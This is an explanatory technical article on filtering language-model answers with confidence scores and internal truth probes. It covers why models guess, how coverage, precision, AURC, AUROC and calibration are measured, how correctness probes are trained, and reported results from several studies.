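# Selective answering with internal truth probes: how many questions a model answers and how often it is right

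## What is selective answering, and how are coverage and precision measured?

Selective answering means showing a language model's answer only if a confidence score for that answer passes a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. The model itself is unchanged. If wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, this filter raises precision, the share of shown answers that are correct. It also lowers coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer. One source of the score is a truth probe, a small, usually linear classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement or answer is true.

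### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, if the digits are read day first. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare writing a valid response with the easier task of telling valid responses from invalid ones. Any language model doubles as a classifier for the easier task: count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the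 set of plausible errors. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid responses and random errors, V is the set of valid responses, and δ is a calibration gap that pretraining tends to keep small. If a birthday never occurs in the training text, no classifier can pick it out, and there are 364 wrong dates for the one right date, so the subtracted terms make little difference. In a stylised setting with arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. Country capitals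 occur many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later stages of training could in principle remove these errors, but accuracy scoring works against that. It gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly above that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Training on human preferences can have the same effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer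 to a hedged one, and the reward model learns this preference.

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L), so guessing is worthwhile above 50% with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3 and above 90% with a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues added such rules to the SimpleQA questions and gave them to four models then at the frontier. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Stating the penalty did not by itself produce good abstention, so a filter outside the model could still help.

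Some theorists hold that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable ground truth on all inputs. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the system has to answer every question, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that models can abstain when uncertain.

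### The reject option

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. He assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and used statistical decision theory to find the best recognition system for those weights. In many applications, nobody knows what the weights should be. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) therefore studied how much accuracy a classifier gains for the coverage it gives up. They called this the risk–coverage trade-off and adopted the term "selective classification".

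Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks. Their selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier f with a selection function g, which returns 1 for "show f's answer" and 0 for "don't know". The value of g depends on whether a score passes a threshold. They compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the network's highest class probability, and the second was how little its output varied across repeated runs with random units switched off. With coverage fixed at 60%, the error rate was 10% using the first score and more than 20% using the second. Most of the later literature is about finding a better score.

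In an experiment on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues drew two independent answers from a language model and showed the first only if the same model judged the two consistent. Coverage and precision can be calculated from two scores they report. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer is the share answered wrongly.

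| Model | Coverage without filter | Precision without filter | Coverage with filter | Precision with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

The filter raised precision for all four models, by 8 to 22 points. Accuracy over all questions fell for all four (for GPT-5, from 49% to 42%) because the filter also removed some correct answers. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore give each model a lower score with the filter than without it.

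### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of activations for each token, called the hidden state. A truth probe takes hidden states as input. A correctness probe is a truth probe trained on the model's own answers, each graded right or wrong.

Grading usually means comparing an answer with a reference answer, either by matching the strings or by having a second language model judge whether they agree. Model graders make mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. Such mistakes distort the measured precision, and also the probe if the same grader labelled its training data.

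Other scores need no access to hidden states. Self-evaluation is any method that prompts the model to judge its own answer. The simplest version is stated confidence, where the model writes a number or phrase for how sure it is. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses stated confidence because it works with commercial models that return only text. Another version, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability that the model gives to the token "True". This requires access to token probabilities.

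A further group of scores comes from sampling. A model's output is a probability distribution over the next token, and drawing from it at random gives different answers on different runs. Majority voting samples several answers and chooses the most frequent one; the winner's share of the votes can serve as its confidence. Semantic entropy starts from the same samples but first groups the ones that mean the same thing, typically by testing whether each implies the other. With p(m) as the share of samples that carry meaning m,

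$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_m p(m)\,\ln p(m)$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten samples share one meaning, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ. It would have flagged the three birthdays above. It cannot detect an error when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, call such cases "confidently wrong". They found that many of a small Qwen model's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had an entropy near zero.

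### Coverage, precision and the answers lost

Suppose a model answers ten questions and some method scores each answer between 0 and 1. The fourth, seventh, eighth and tenth answers are wrong. Each row below gives the result of setting the threshold at that row's score, so that the system shows that answer and all those above it.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Precision | Selective risk | Share of correct answers kept |
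|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 100% | 0 | 17% |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 100% | 0 | 33% |
| 0.85 | right | 30% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.70 | right | 50% | 80% | 0.200 | 67% |
| 0.60 | right | 60% | 83% | 0.167 | 83% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 70% | 71% | 0.286 | 83% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 80% | 63% | 0.375 | 83% |
| 0.30 | right | 90% | 67% | 0.333 | 100% |
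| 0.10 | wrong | 100% | 60% | 0.400 | 100% |

Write aᵢ = 1 if the system shows answer i and 0 if it withholds it, and cᵢ = 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For n questions,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = 1 - \text{precision}$$

A threshold of 0.85 gives 30% coverage and 100% precision. Lowering it to 0.60 gives 60% coverage and 83% precision, and answering everything gives 100% coverage and 60% precision. A stricter threshold does not always raise precision. Moving from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers it from 83% to 75%, because this removes two correct answers and keeps the wrong one, which scored 0.80.

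The last column matters because a system can always cut its errors by refusing more. The share of correct answers kept is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i} = \frac{\text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{accuracy with no filter}}$$

At a threshold of 0.85, precision is perfect, but half of the correct answers are withheld. Zong and colleagues add the share of correct answers shown to the share of wrong answers withheld, then subtract one. Random abstention scores 0 on average and perfect abstention scores 1. At the threshold of 0.60, the ten answers score 0.83 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.58. Zong and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, shows why precision should be reported with a second measure. When the model was told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, 78% of the answers it gave were correct, against 47% without that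 instruction. But coverage fell to 29%, and the model withheld answers to more than half of the questions that it got right when forced to guess.

### The whole curve in one number

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. An application uses one point on it: somebody fixes the tolerable error rate and takes all the coverage available, or fixes the coverage and takes the lowest risk. To compare scores without committing to a point, researchers use the area under the curve, AURC, where lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, compute it as a plain average. With rₖ as the selective risk when the system shows the k highest-scoring answers,

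$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

The risk column of the table averages 0.201. A score that ordered the answers at random would, on average, have a flat curve at the overall error rate of 0.4.

Errors near the top of the ranking count the most, because a wrong answer at rank j is included in every average from j onwards. The wrong answer scored 0.80 contributes 0.110 of the 0.201, while the one scored 0.10 contributes 0.010. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the continuous version, where each error has weight −ln(1 − G) and G is the share of answers that score lower.

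Even a perfect ranking has an area above zero, since at full coverage the system has to show its wrong answers too. With all six right answers on top, the risks are six zeros and then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, which average 0.113. Excess AURC is the distance from that ideal:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} = 0.201 - 0.113 \approx 0.088$$

Geifman and colleagues subtracted the perfect area to allow comparisons between problems, but this works only in part. For a large test set with overall error rate r, they approximate the perfect area as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). A random score has area r, so its excess is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.31 for a model that errs 40% of the time and 0.09 for one that errs 10% of the time, although both scores are equally uninformative. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) also criticizes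 excess AURC for remaining sensitive to the model's overall accuracy. Comparisons between scores are safest on the same model and the same questions.

Papers also differ in how they compute the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines from coverage 1/n to 1 and divides by the width of that interval. For the ten answers, this barely changes the AURC but raises the excess from 0.088 to 0.098. The difference would be negligible with thousands of questions.

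### Ranking and calibration

AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. For n₊ correct and n₋ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with the correct answer on top}}{n_+ \, n_-}$$

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The wrong answers, from the top of the list down, have 3, 5, 5 and 6 correct ones above them. The total is 19 of 24, or about 0.79. Random ranking would average 0.5.

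AUROC weights all pairs equally, but precision under a strict filter depends mostly on the top-ranked answers. If the wrong answers are moved to ranks 2, 8, 9 and 10, AUROC is still 19/24, but precision at 30% coverage falls from 100% to 67%, and AURC rises from 0.201 to 0.258. At 70% coverage the new order has higher precision, 86% against 71%, so the two curves cross. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better risk–coverage curve throughout exactly when it has the better ROC curve throughout (AUROC is the area under the ROC curve). When the curves cross, AUROC alone can mislead. Phillips and colleagues found this problem with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where no threshold on an entropy score brought the error rate to 15% or below at a useful coverage.

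Everything so far depends only on the order of the scores. Divide all ten by ten, so that they run from 0.095 down to 0.010, and a threshold of 0.06 selects the same six answers that 0.60 selected before. The curve, the AURC and the AUROC are all unchanged. As probabilities the new scores are absurd: they average 6% for answers that are right 60% of the time. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is a separate property. The usual measure is expected calibration error, ECE, which sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean score:

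$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\,\bigr|$$

With five bins of equal width (a score on a boundary goes into the lower bin), the original scores have an ECE of 0.13 and the shrunken ones 0.54. The choice of bins affects ECE a good deal on small samples. A single bin would give the original scores an ECE of 0.01, because their average, 0.61, is close to the overall accuracy.

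In the opposite case, every answer gets a score of 0.60. The ECE is zero, but the score is useless as a filter because any threshold shows all ten answers or none. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore ask only that a confidence score rank answers coherently. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to apply the rule that a penalty of 3 justifies answering above 75%. That rule would withhold every answer if it were applied to the shrunken scores.

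### Questions and samples

The example has one answer per question, but many experiments with probes draw several samples per question and score each one. "The share kept" can then mean the share of samples kept or the share of questions that get an answer. Coverage here always means the share of questions. Suppose there are ten questions with ten samples each, and a filter keeps 30 of the 100 samples. If it keeps all ten samples for three easy questions, the other seven get no answer and coverage is 30%. If it keeps three samples for each question, every question gets an answer and coverage is 100%.

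Precision has the same ambiguity. Suppose the filter keeps ten correct samples for one question and one wrong sample for another. Precision is 10/11, or 91%, if we count samples, but 50% if we count questions. Easy questions tend to supply most of the surviving samples, so precision per sample will often overstate how well the filter works.

Pooling samples also affects AUROC. A score that depends only on how easy a question is gives all ten samples for that question the same value, but it can reach a high AUROC over the pool because correct samples cluster on easy questions. Its within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question, would be 0.5. Such a score could help decide which questions to answer, but not which of a question's samples to choose.

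## How is a probe trained to judge a model's answers?

A correctness probe is small. For a hidden state of d numbers, a linear probe has d weights and one offset. Most of the work is producing graded answers to train the probe on and choosing which hidden state to use as its input.

### The recipe

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained probes for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. "Where was X born?" is harder to grade, since a city and a country could both be right.

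The first step is to collect answers from the model. For each training question, Gekhman and colleagues took the greedy answer, which is fixed because the model picks the most probable token at every step. They also sampled 200 answers at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more common, and 2 is high enough to produce mistakes even where the greedy answer is right.

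The next step is to grade the answers. Exact string matching takes little compute but misses paraphrases, and it recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. Gekhman and colleagues therefore gave the remaining answers to a larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, with a fixed sequence of checks. After comparing its grades with their own labels for 1,080 answers, they estimate that 91% to 100% of the answers it graded correct were correct, and that it missed almost no correct answers.

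The model then processes the question followed by the answer, and the researcher stores the hidden state h at one layer and one token. The researcher can also use an answer from another source and feed it in as though the model had just written it, which is called teacher forcing.

The probe turns h into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A weighted sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. With cᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training looks for the w and b that minimise

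$$-\sum_i \bigl[c_i \ln p_i + (1 - c_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.1. The last term is an optional penalty on large probe weights. It helps because a hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and some of them will correlate with the grades by chance. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's weights.

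Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so researchers usually train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on held-out validation questions. These have to be separate from the test questions, because the top score among several dozen layers is partly luck and would make the probe look better than it is. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got the best results from a broad band of layers about 60% to 65% of the way through two reasoning models.

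Test facts also have to stay out of the training set, or the probe could score well by memorising them. Removing duplicate questions is not always enough, because if A married B, a training question about whom A married covers the same fact as a test question about whom B married. Gekhman and colleagues removed such training questions too. They ended up with 2,000 training questions, and a probe trained on 1,000 did almost as well.

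### Where the probe reads

A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The token a probe reads from therefore limits the information available to it.

The earliest useful position for a probe is the end of the prompt. A probe there, following Kadavath and colleagues (2022), estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly before it has written anything. A system can use that score to abstain without generating an answer. But all answers sampled for a question get the same score, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5.

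*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared this position with three later ones. The models generated answers of unrestricted length with greedy decoding. The table gives the probes' AUROC on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (WinoBias), and mathematics problems.

| Position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, pronouns | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, pronouns | Llama 3 8B, maths |
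|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last token but one | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The exact answer tokens are the ones that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", they are the tokens of "Hartford". Reading the last of them gave the best result in all six columns. It beat reading the last token of the response by 0.02 for Llama on trivia, the smallest gap, and by 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics, the largest.

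A probe that reads the model's state later is sometimes less accurate. For Mistral on trivia, the probe at the end of the question outperformed the one at the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal immediately after the prompt, which faded as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and partly recovered towards the end. They tested one answer per question, so some of the AUROC at every position may come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Reading at the exact answer also requires an extra step to locate it in the response, for which Orgad and colleagues used a language model.

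Xi and colleagues worked with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer, and their probe reads the last token before that answer. By that point, the chain of thought has often named the answer. For example, when asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B wrote that it thought York was selected in 1990, and then answered "York". The correct answer is Glasgow, but the probe gave "York" a score of 0.665. Because chains of thought differ between samples, this probe can give two answers to the same question different scores. Without a chain of thought, the last token before the answer is the end of the prompt, so all answers to the same question again get the same score.

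A long response can contain many claims, some right and some wrong, so a single score is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They asked models for detailed answers full of names, dates and citations, then had Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, mark each of these entities as supported or not. If it found too little information about an entity, that entity counted as fabricated.

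These labels are noisier than grades for short answers. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the labeling procedure found 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Labelling whole entities creates a further problem. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, yet every token inherits the label "fabricated". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses. With yᵢ = 1 for a token in a fabricated entity, yₛ = 1 for a fabricated entity s, and BCE for the same logarithmic loss as above,

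$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i \alpha_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

Here the score p is the probability of fabrication. The left-hand sum covers every token and gives those inside entities ten times the weight (αᵢ = 10), because other tokens greatly outnumber them. The right-hand sum uses only the highest score within each entity, so a fabricated entity needs just one high-scoring token, while a supported one needs low scores on all its tokens. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from all tokens and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

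On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe separated fabricated from supported entities with an AUROC of 0.87. Adding small trainable matrices to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA, raised this to 0.90. But unlike a linear probe alone, these matrices alter the model's computation, so they can change its answers.

### Which answers to train on

The simplest training set pools graded answers to all kinds of questions. Xi and colleagues trained this way on 10,000 trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues used one greedy answer per question, so no question in their training data has both a right and a wrong answer.

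Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe trained on answers pooled across questions could reduce its training loss by detecting whether a question is familiar to the model, without learning anything about the particular answer. This could happen because a model tends to be right on questions it knows and wrong on questions it doesn't.

Their alternative, knowledge-aware probing, uses only questions that the model's greedy answer gets right, as a proxy for knowledge. For each question, the probe is trained on that answer and one wrong answer from the high-temperature samples. Because both answers are to the same question, the probe can't separate them by how familiar the question is. If it gives both the same score p, the pair adds −ln p − ln(1 − p) to the loss, which is smallest at p = 0.5. To lower the loss further, the probe has to find a difference between the answers.

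The source of the wrong answers matters too. Some earlier studies paired the reference answer with an invented wrong one. Models often assign invented answers a low probability, so a probe might learn to recognise improbable text instead of errors. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by using the model's own wrong answers.

They argue these points but did not test them against pooled training. The case for their method is also weaker for selective answering, where a filter decides which questions to answer. It helps such a filter to know whether the model knows the answer, and knowledge-aware training does not train the probe to detect this. The method makes more sense for choosing among several answers to one question, which a later section covers.

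Knowledge-aware scores also need care when read as probabilities. Exactly half of the training answers are correct, but the three models' greedy answers were correct on only 19% to 23% of the test questions. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. For Gemma 2, the probe gave 0.465 to "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 to "Volvo", both correct, and gave 0.065 to "BMW Group" and 0.024 to "BMW". It ranked the correct answers above the wrong ones, but a threshold of 0.5 would withhold them all.

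A semantic entropy probe, introduced by Kossen and colleagues (2024), is instead trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. The researcher samples several answers to each training question and uses their semantic entropy as the training label. This requires no reference answers. Once trained, the probe estimates semantic entropy without repeated sampling. According to Obeso and colleagues, it detects errors somewhat less well than the sampling method. Like that method, it also misses wrong answers that the model repeats consistently, because the training labels mark them as safe.

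### Probes for true and false statements

Many truth probes never see a model's own answers. Researchers give the model statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", with labels for true and false, and train the probe on the resulting hidden states. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, review several versions. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network. Marks and Tegmark (2024) used a simpler rule based on the difference between the average hidden state of true statements and that of false ones. Contrast-consistent search, by Burns and colleagues (2023), does without labels. It uses pairs of contrasting statements, on the assumption that a statement φ and its negation have probabilities that add up to one:

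$$P(\varphi) + P(\neg\varphi) = 1$$

Statement probes and correctness probes differ mainly in their training examples. Researchers write the falsehoods used to train a statement probe, and the model might never produce many of them. A correctness probe instead learns from mistakes the model actually makes, which are the ones a filter has to catch.

Statement probes also have trouble with statements about things that never appeared in a model's training text. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if Bissau never occurred in the training text, the model has no basis for treating the statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these sentences as true or false,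 even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a procedure that lets such probes return "neither".

Their own probe learns "neither" as a third class and uses every token of the sentence instead of only the last. It did better both on the topic it was trained on and on other topics. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which is evidence against the assumption that the two are ends of a single scale.

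*Does It Know?* (2023) extends contrast-consistent search with a third class, "uncertain", which can serve directly as a reason to abstain. Training again needs no labelled data. Used as a selective classifier, the probe labels statements true or false and abstains on those it classes as uncertain. This improved accuracy across a range of models and tasks. To check the uncertain class, the paper introduces a small dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. A model could not have learned about events after its training cutoff, so "uncertain" is the right class for statements about them. The probe judges statements, so using it to filter a model's answers would require first turning each answer into a statement.

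### How many dimensions carry the signal

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, examined how much of the hidden state a probe needs. They used 11 models from five families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. The data were TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Linear probes reached AUROCs from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B. A probe given only the answer's length reached 0.54.

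Cho and colleagues then compressed the hidden states to a few dimensions, chosen for how strongly they vary with the correctness label, and trained probes on those. The probes did best with 2 to 8 dimensions for every model, though the original hidden states had at least 768. Adding more dimensions mostly added noise. The score for GPT-2 fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, while Qwen2.5 14B lost only about 0.01 from its peak. A single dimension came within 0.07 of the best result for every model, so most of the signal lies along one direction and the others refine it.

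Within this small space, a very simple rule was enough. With μ_c as the average hidden state of correct answers and μ_i as that of incorrect ones, the score is

$$\text{conf}(h) = \frac{e^{-\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert}}{e^{-\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert} + e^{-\lVert h - \mu_i \rVert}}$$

The score is above 0.5 when h is closer to μ_c, the average for correct answers, than to μ_i, the average for incorrect ones. The boundary, where h is equally far from both averages, is flat like the logistic probe's, and w points from μ_i towards μ_c. The rule's AUROC came within 0.02 of the trained probe's. The rule needs few labels because an average is easier to estimate than a full set of weights. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100.

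These figures are for answers that Cho and colleagues fed to the models by teacher forcing, so the AUROC of 0.97 is not comparable with the 0.83 that Orgad and colleagues measured on a Llama model's own trivia answers. Cho and colleagues leave open whether the same geometry holds for text that models write freely, and they do not know what the individual dimensions represent.

### What a probe's success does not show

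A high AUROC shows that a linear rule can pick out something in the hidden state that varies with correctness. That is enough to filter answers, at least on questions similar to the training questions; a later section covers other questions. A high AUROC does not show that the probe's output reflects what the model believes.

A probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a hidden state may carry the information that an answer is probably wrong without carrying the right answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that a middling score, such as 0.5, might mean that the model has no information either way, or that the probe failed to find information that is there.

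Another reason for caution is that a probe can work about as well on text from a different model. Obeso and colleagues ran text written by one model through a second model and applied the second model's LoRA probe. The probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the second model's own text. The probe had no access to the first model's internal signs of uncertainty, so it must have used the text itself and what the second model had learned about the subject.

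Good detection also doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it writes. In the Volvo example, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 as its answer, although the probe ranked both correct answers higher. To test whether a model uses the signal, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Cho and colleagues added multiples of the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% with no intervention, 52% with the strongest push towards "correct" and 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect". Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore has some influence on what the model writes, but most of the errors remained even with the strongest push towards "correct".

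Cho and colleagues also erased the direction from the hidden states, and detection then fell to chance in all five models they tested. This shows that a linear probe depends on that direction. It is little evidence of whether the model also depends on it, because they measured the probe's performance and not the model's answers.

Two probes can also influence a model's output about equally but differ in how well they classify statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted hidden states along the directions of several probes and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct continuation than that of a random one. A probe designed by Bürger and colleagues (2024) had nearly as large an effect as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own (0.41 against 0.44 on a standardised scale), but it was much worse at classifying statements, especially on topics outside its training data.

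## How much precision does a probe buy for the answers it withholds?

Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B's answers to SimpleQA's short factual questions while the model was still writing them. Precision rose from 28% to 50%, while coverage fell from 76% to 19%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how well other filters perform. The main alternatives are semantic entropy and agreement among sampled answers, neither of which needs graded answers for training.

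### Stopping an answer midway

This experiment uses the token-level probe with LoRA matrices, which scores how likely each token is to belong to a fabrication. If any token scores above a threshold t, the system stops the answer and writes something like "I don't know". A threshold of 1 never stops an answer, and lower thresholds are stricter.

On Llama 3.1 8B, adding these matrices made the model's answers worse. GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the altered model's responses to the original's only 36% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 71% to 63%. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the model's next-token probabilities. With this penalty, the altered model won 53% of comparisons and its MMLU score recovered fully, while the probe's AUROC on long responses fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. They used this version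 for selective answering.

The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.5. Coverage is below 100% even without the probe because the models decline some questions on their own. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Coverage without probe | Coverage with probe | Precision without probe | Precision with probe | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
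| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 45% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 7.6% | 18.6% | 37.6% | 52% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 39% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 54% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 29% | 87% |

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B answers 761 of 1,000 questions and gets 212 right. With the probe, it answers 191 and gets 96 right. The probe withholds 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones, or about four wrong for each right one. Withholding answers at random would remove 2.6 wrong answers for each right one, so the probe does better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

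If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the filter raises the model's score from −337 to +1, which is about what it would score by never answering. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the filtered model would still score −189.

The filter doubled precision for Qwen2.5 7B, but nearly nine in ten of the answers shown were still wrong. It kept 29% of the model's correct answers and 13% of its wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half the correct answers too high for practical use.

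The experiment compared the probe only with no filter, so it cannot show whether another score would have kept more correct answers at the same coverage. It also used one threshold for all five models. In tests of other thresholds on Llama 3.3 70B, stricter ones gave higher precision at lower coverage.

### Short answers and long ones

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with entropy for ranking answers. The table gives AUROCs for telling wrong or fabricated content from correct content. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and an answer's score is the highest entropy among its tokens. LongFact asks for detailed factual responses, and HealthBench contains medical conversations. The probes were trained on responses to LongFact and TriviaQA questions, but not on HealthBench or on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

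| Test set | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
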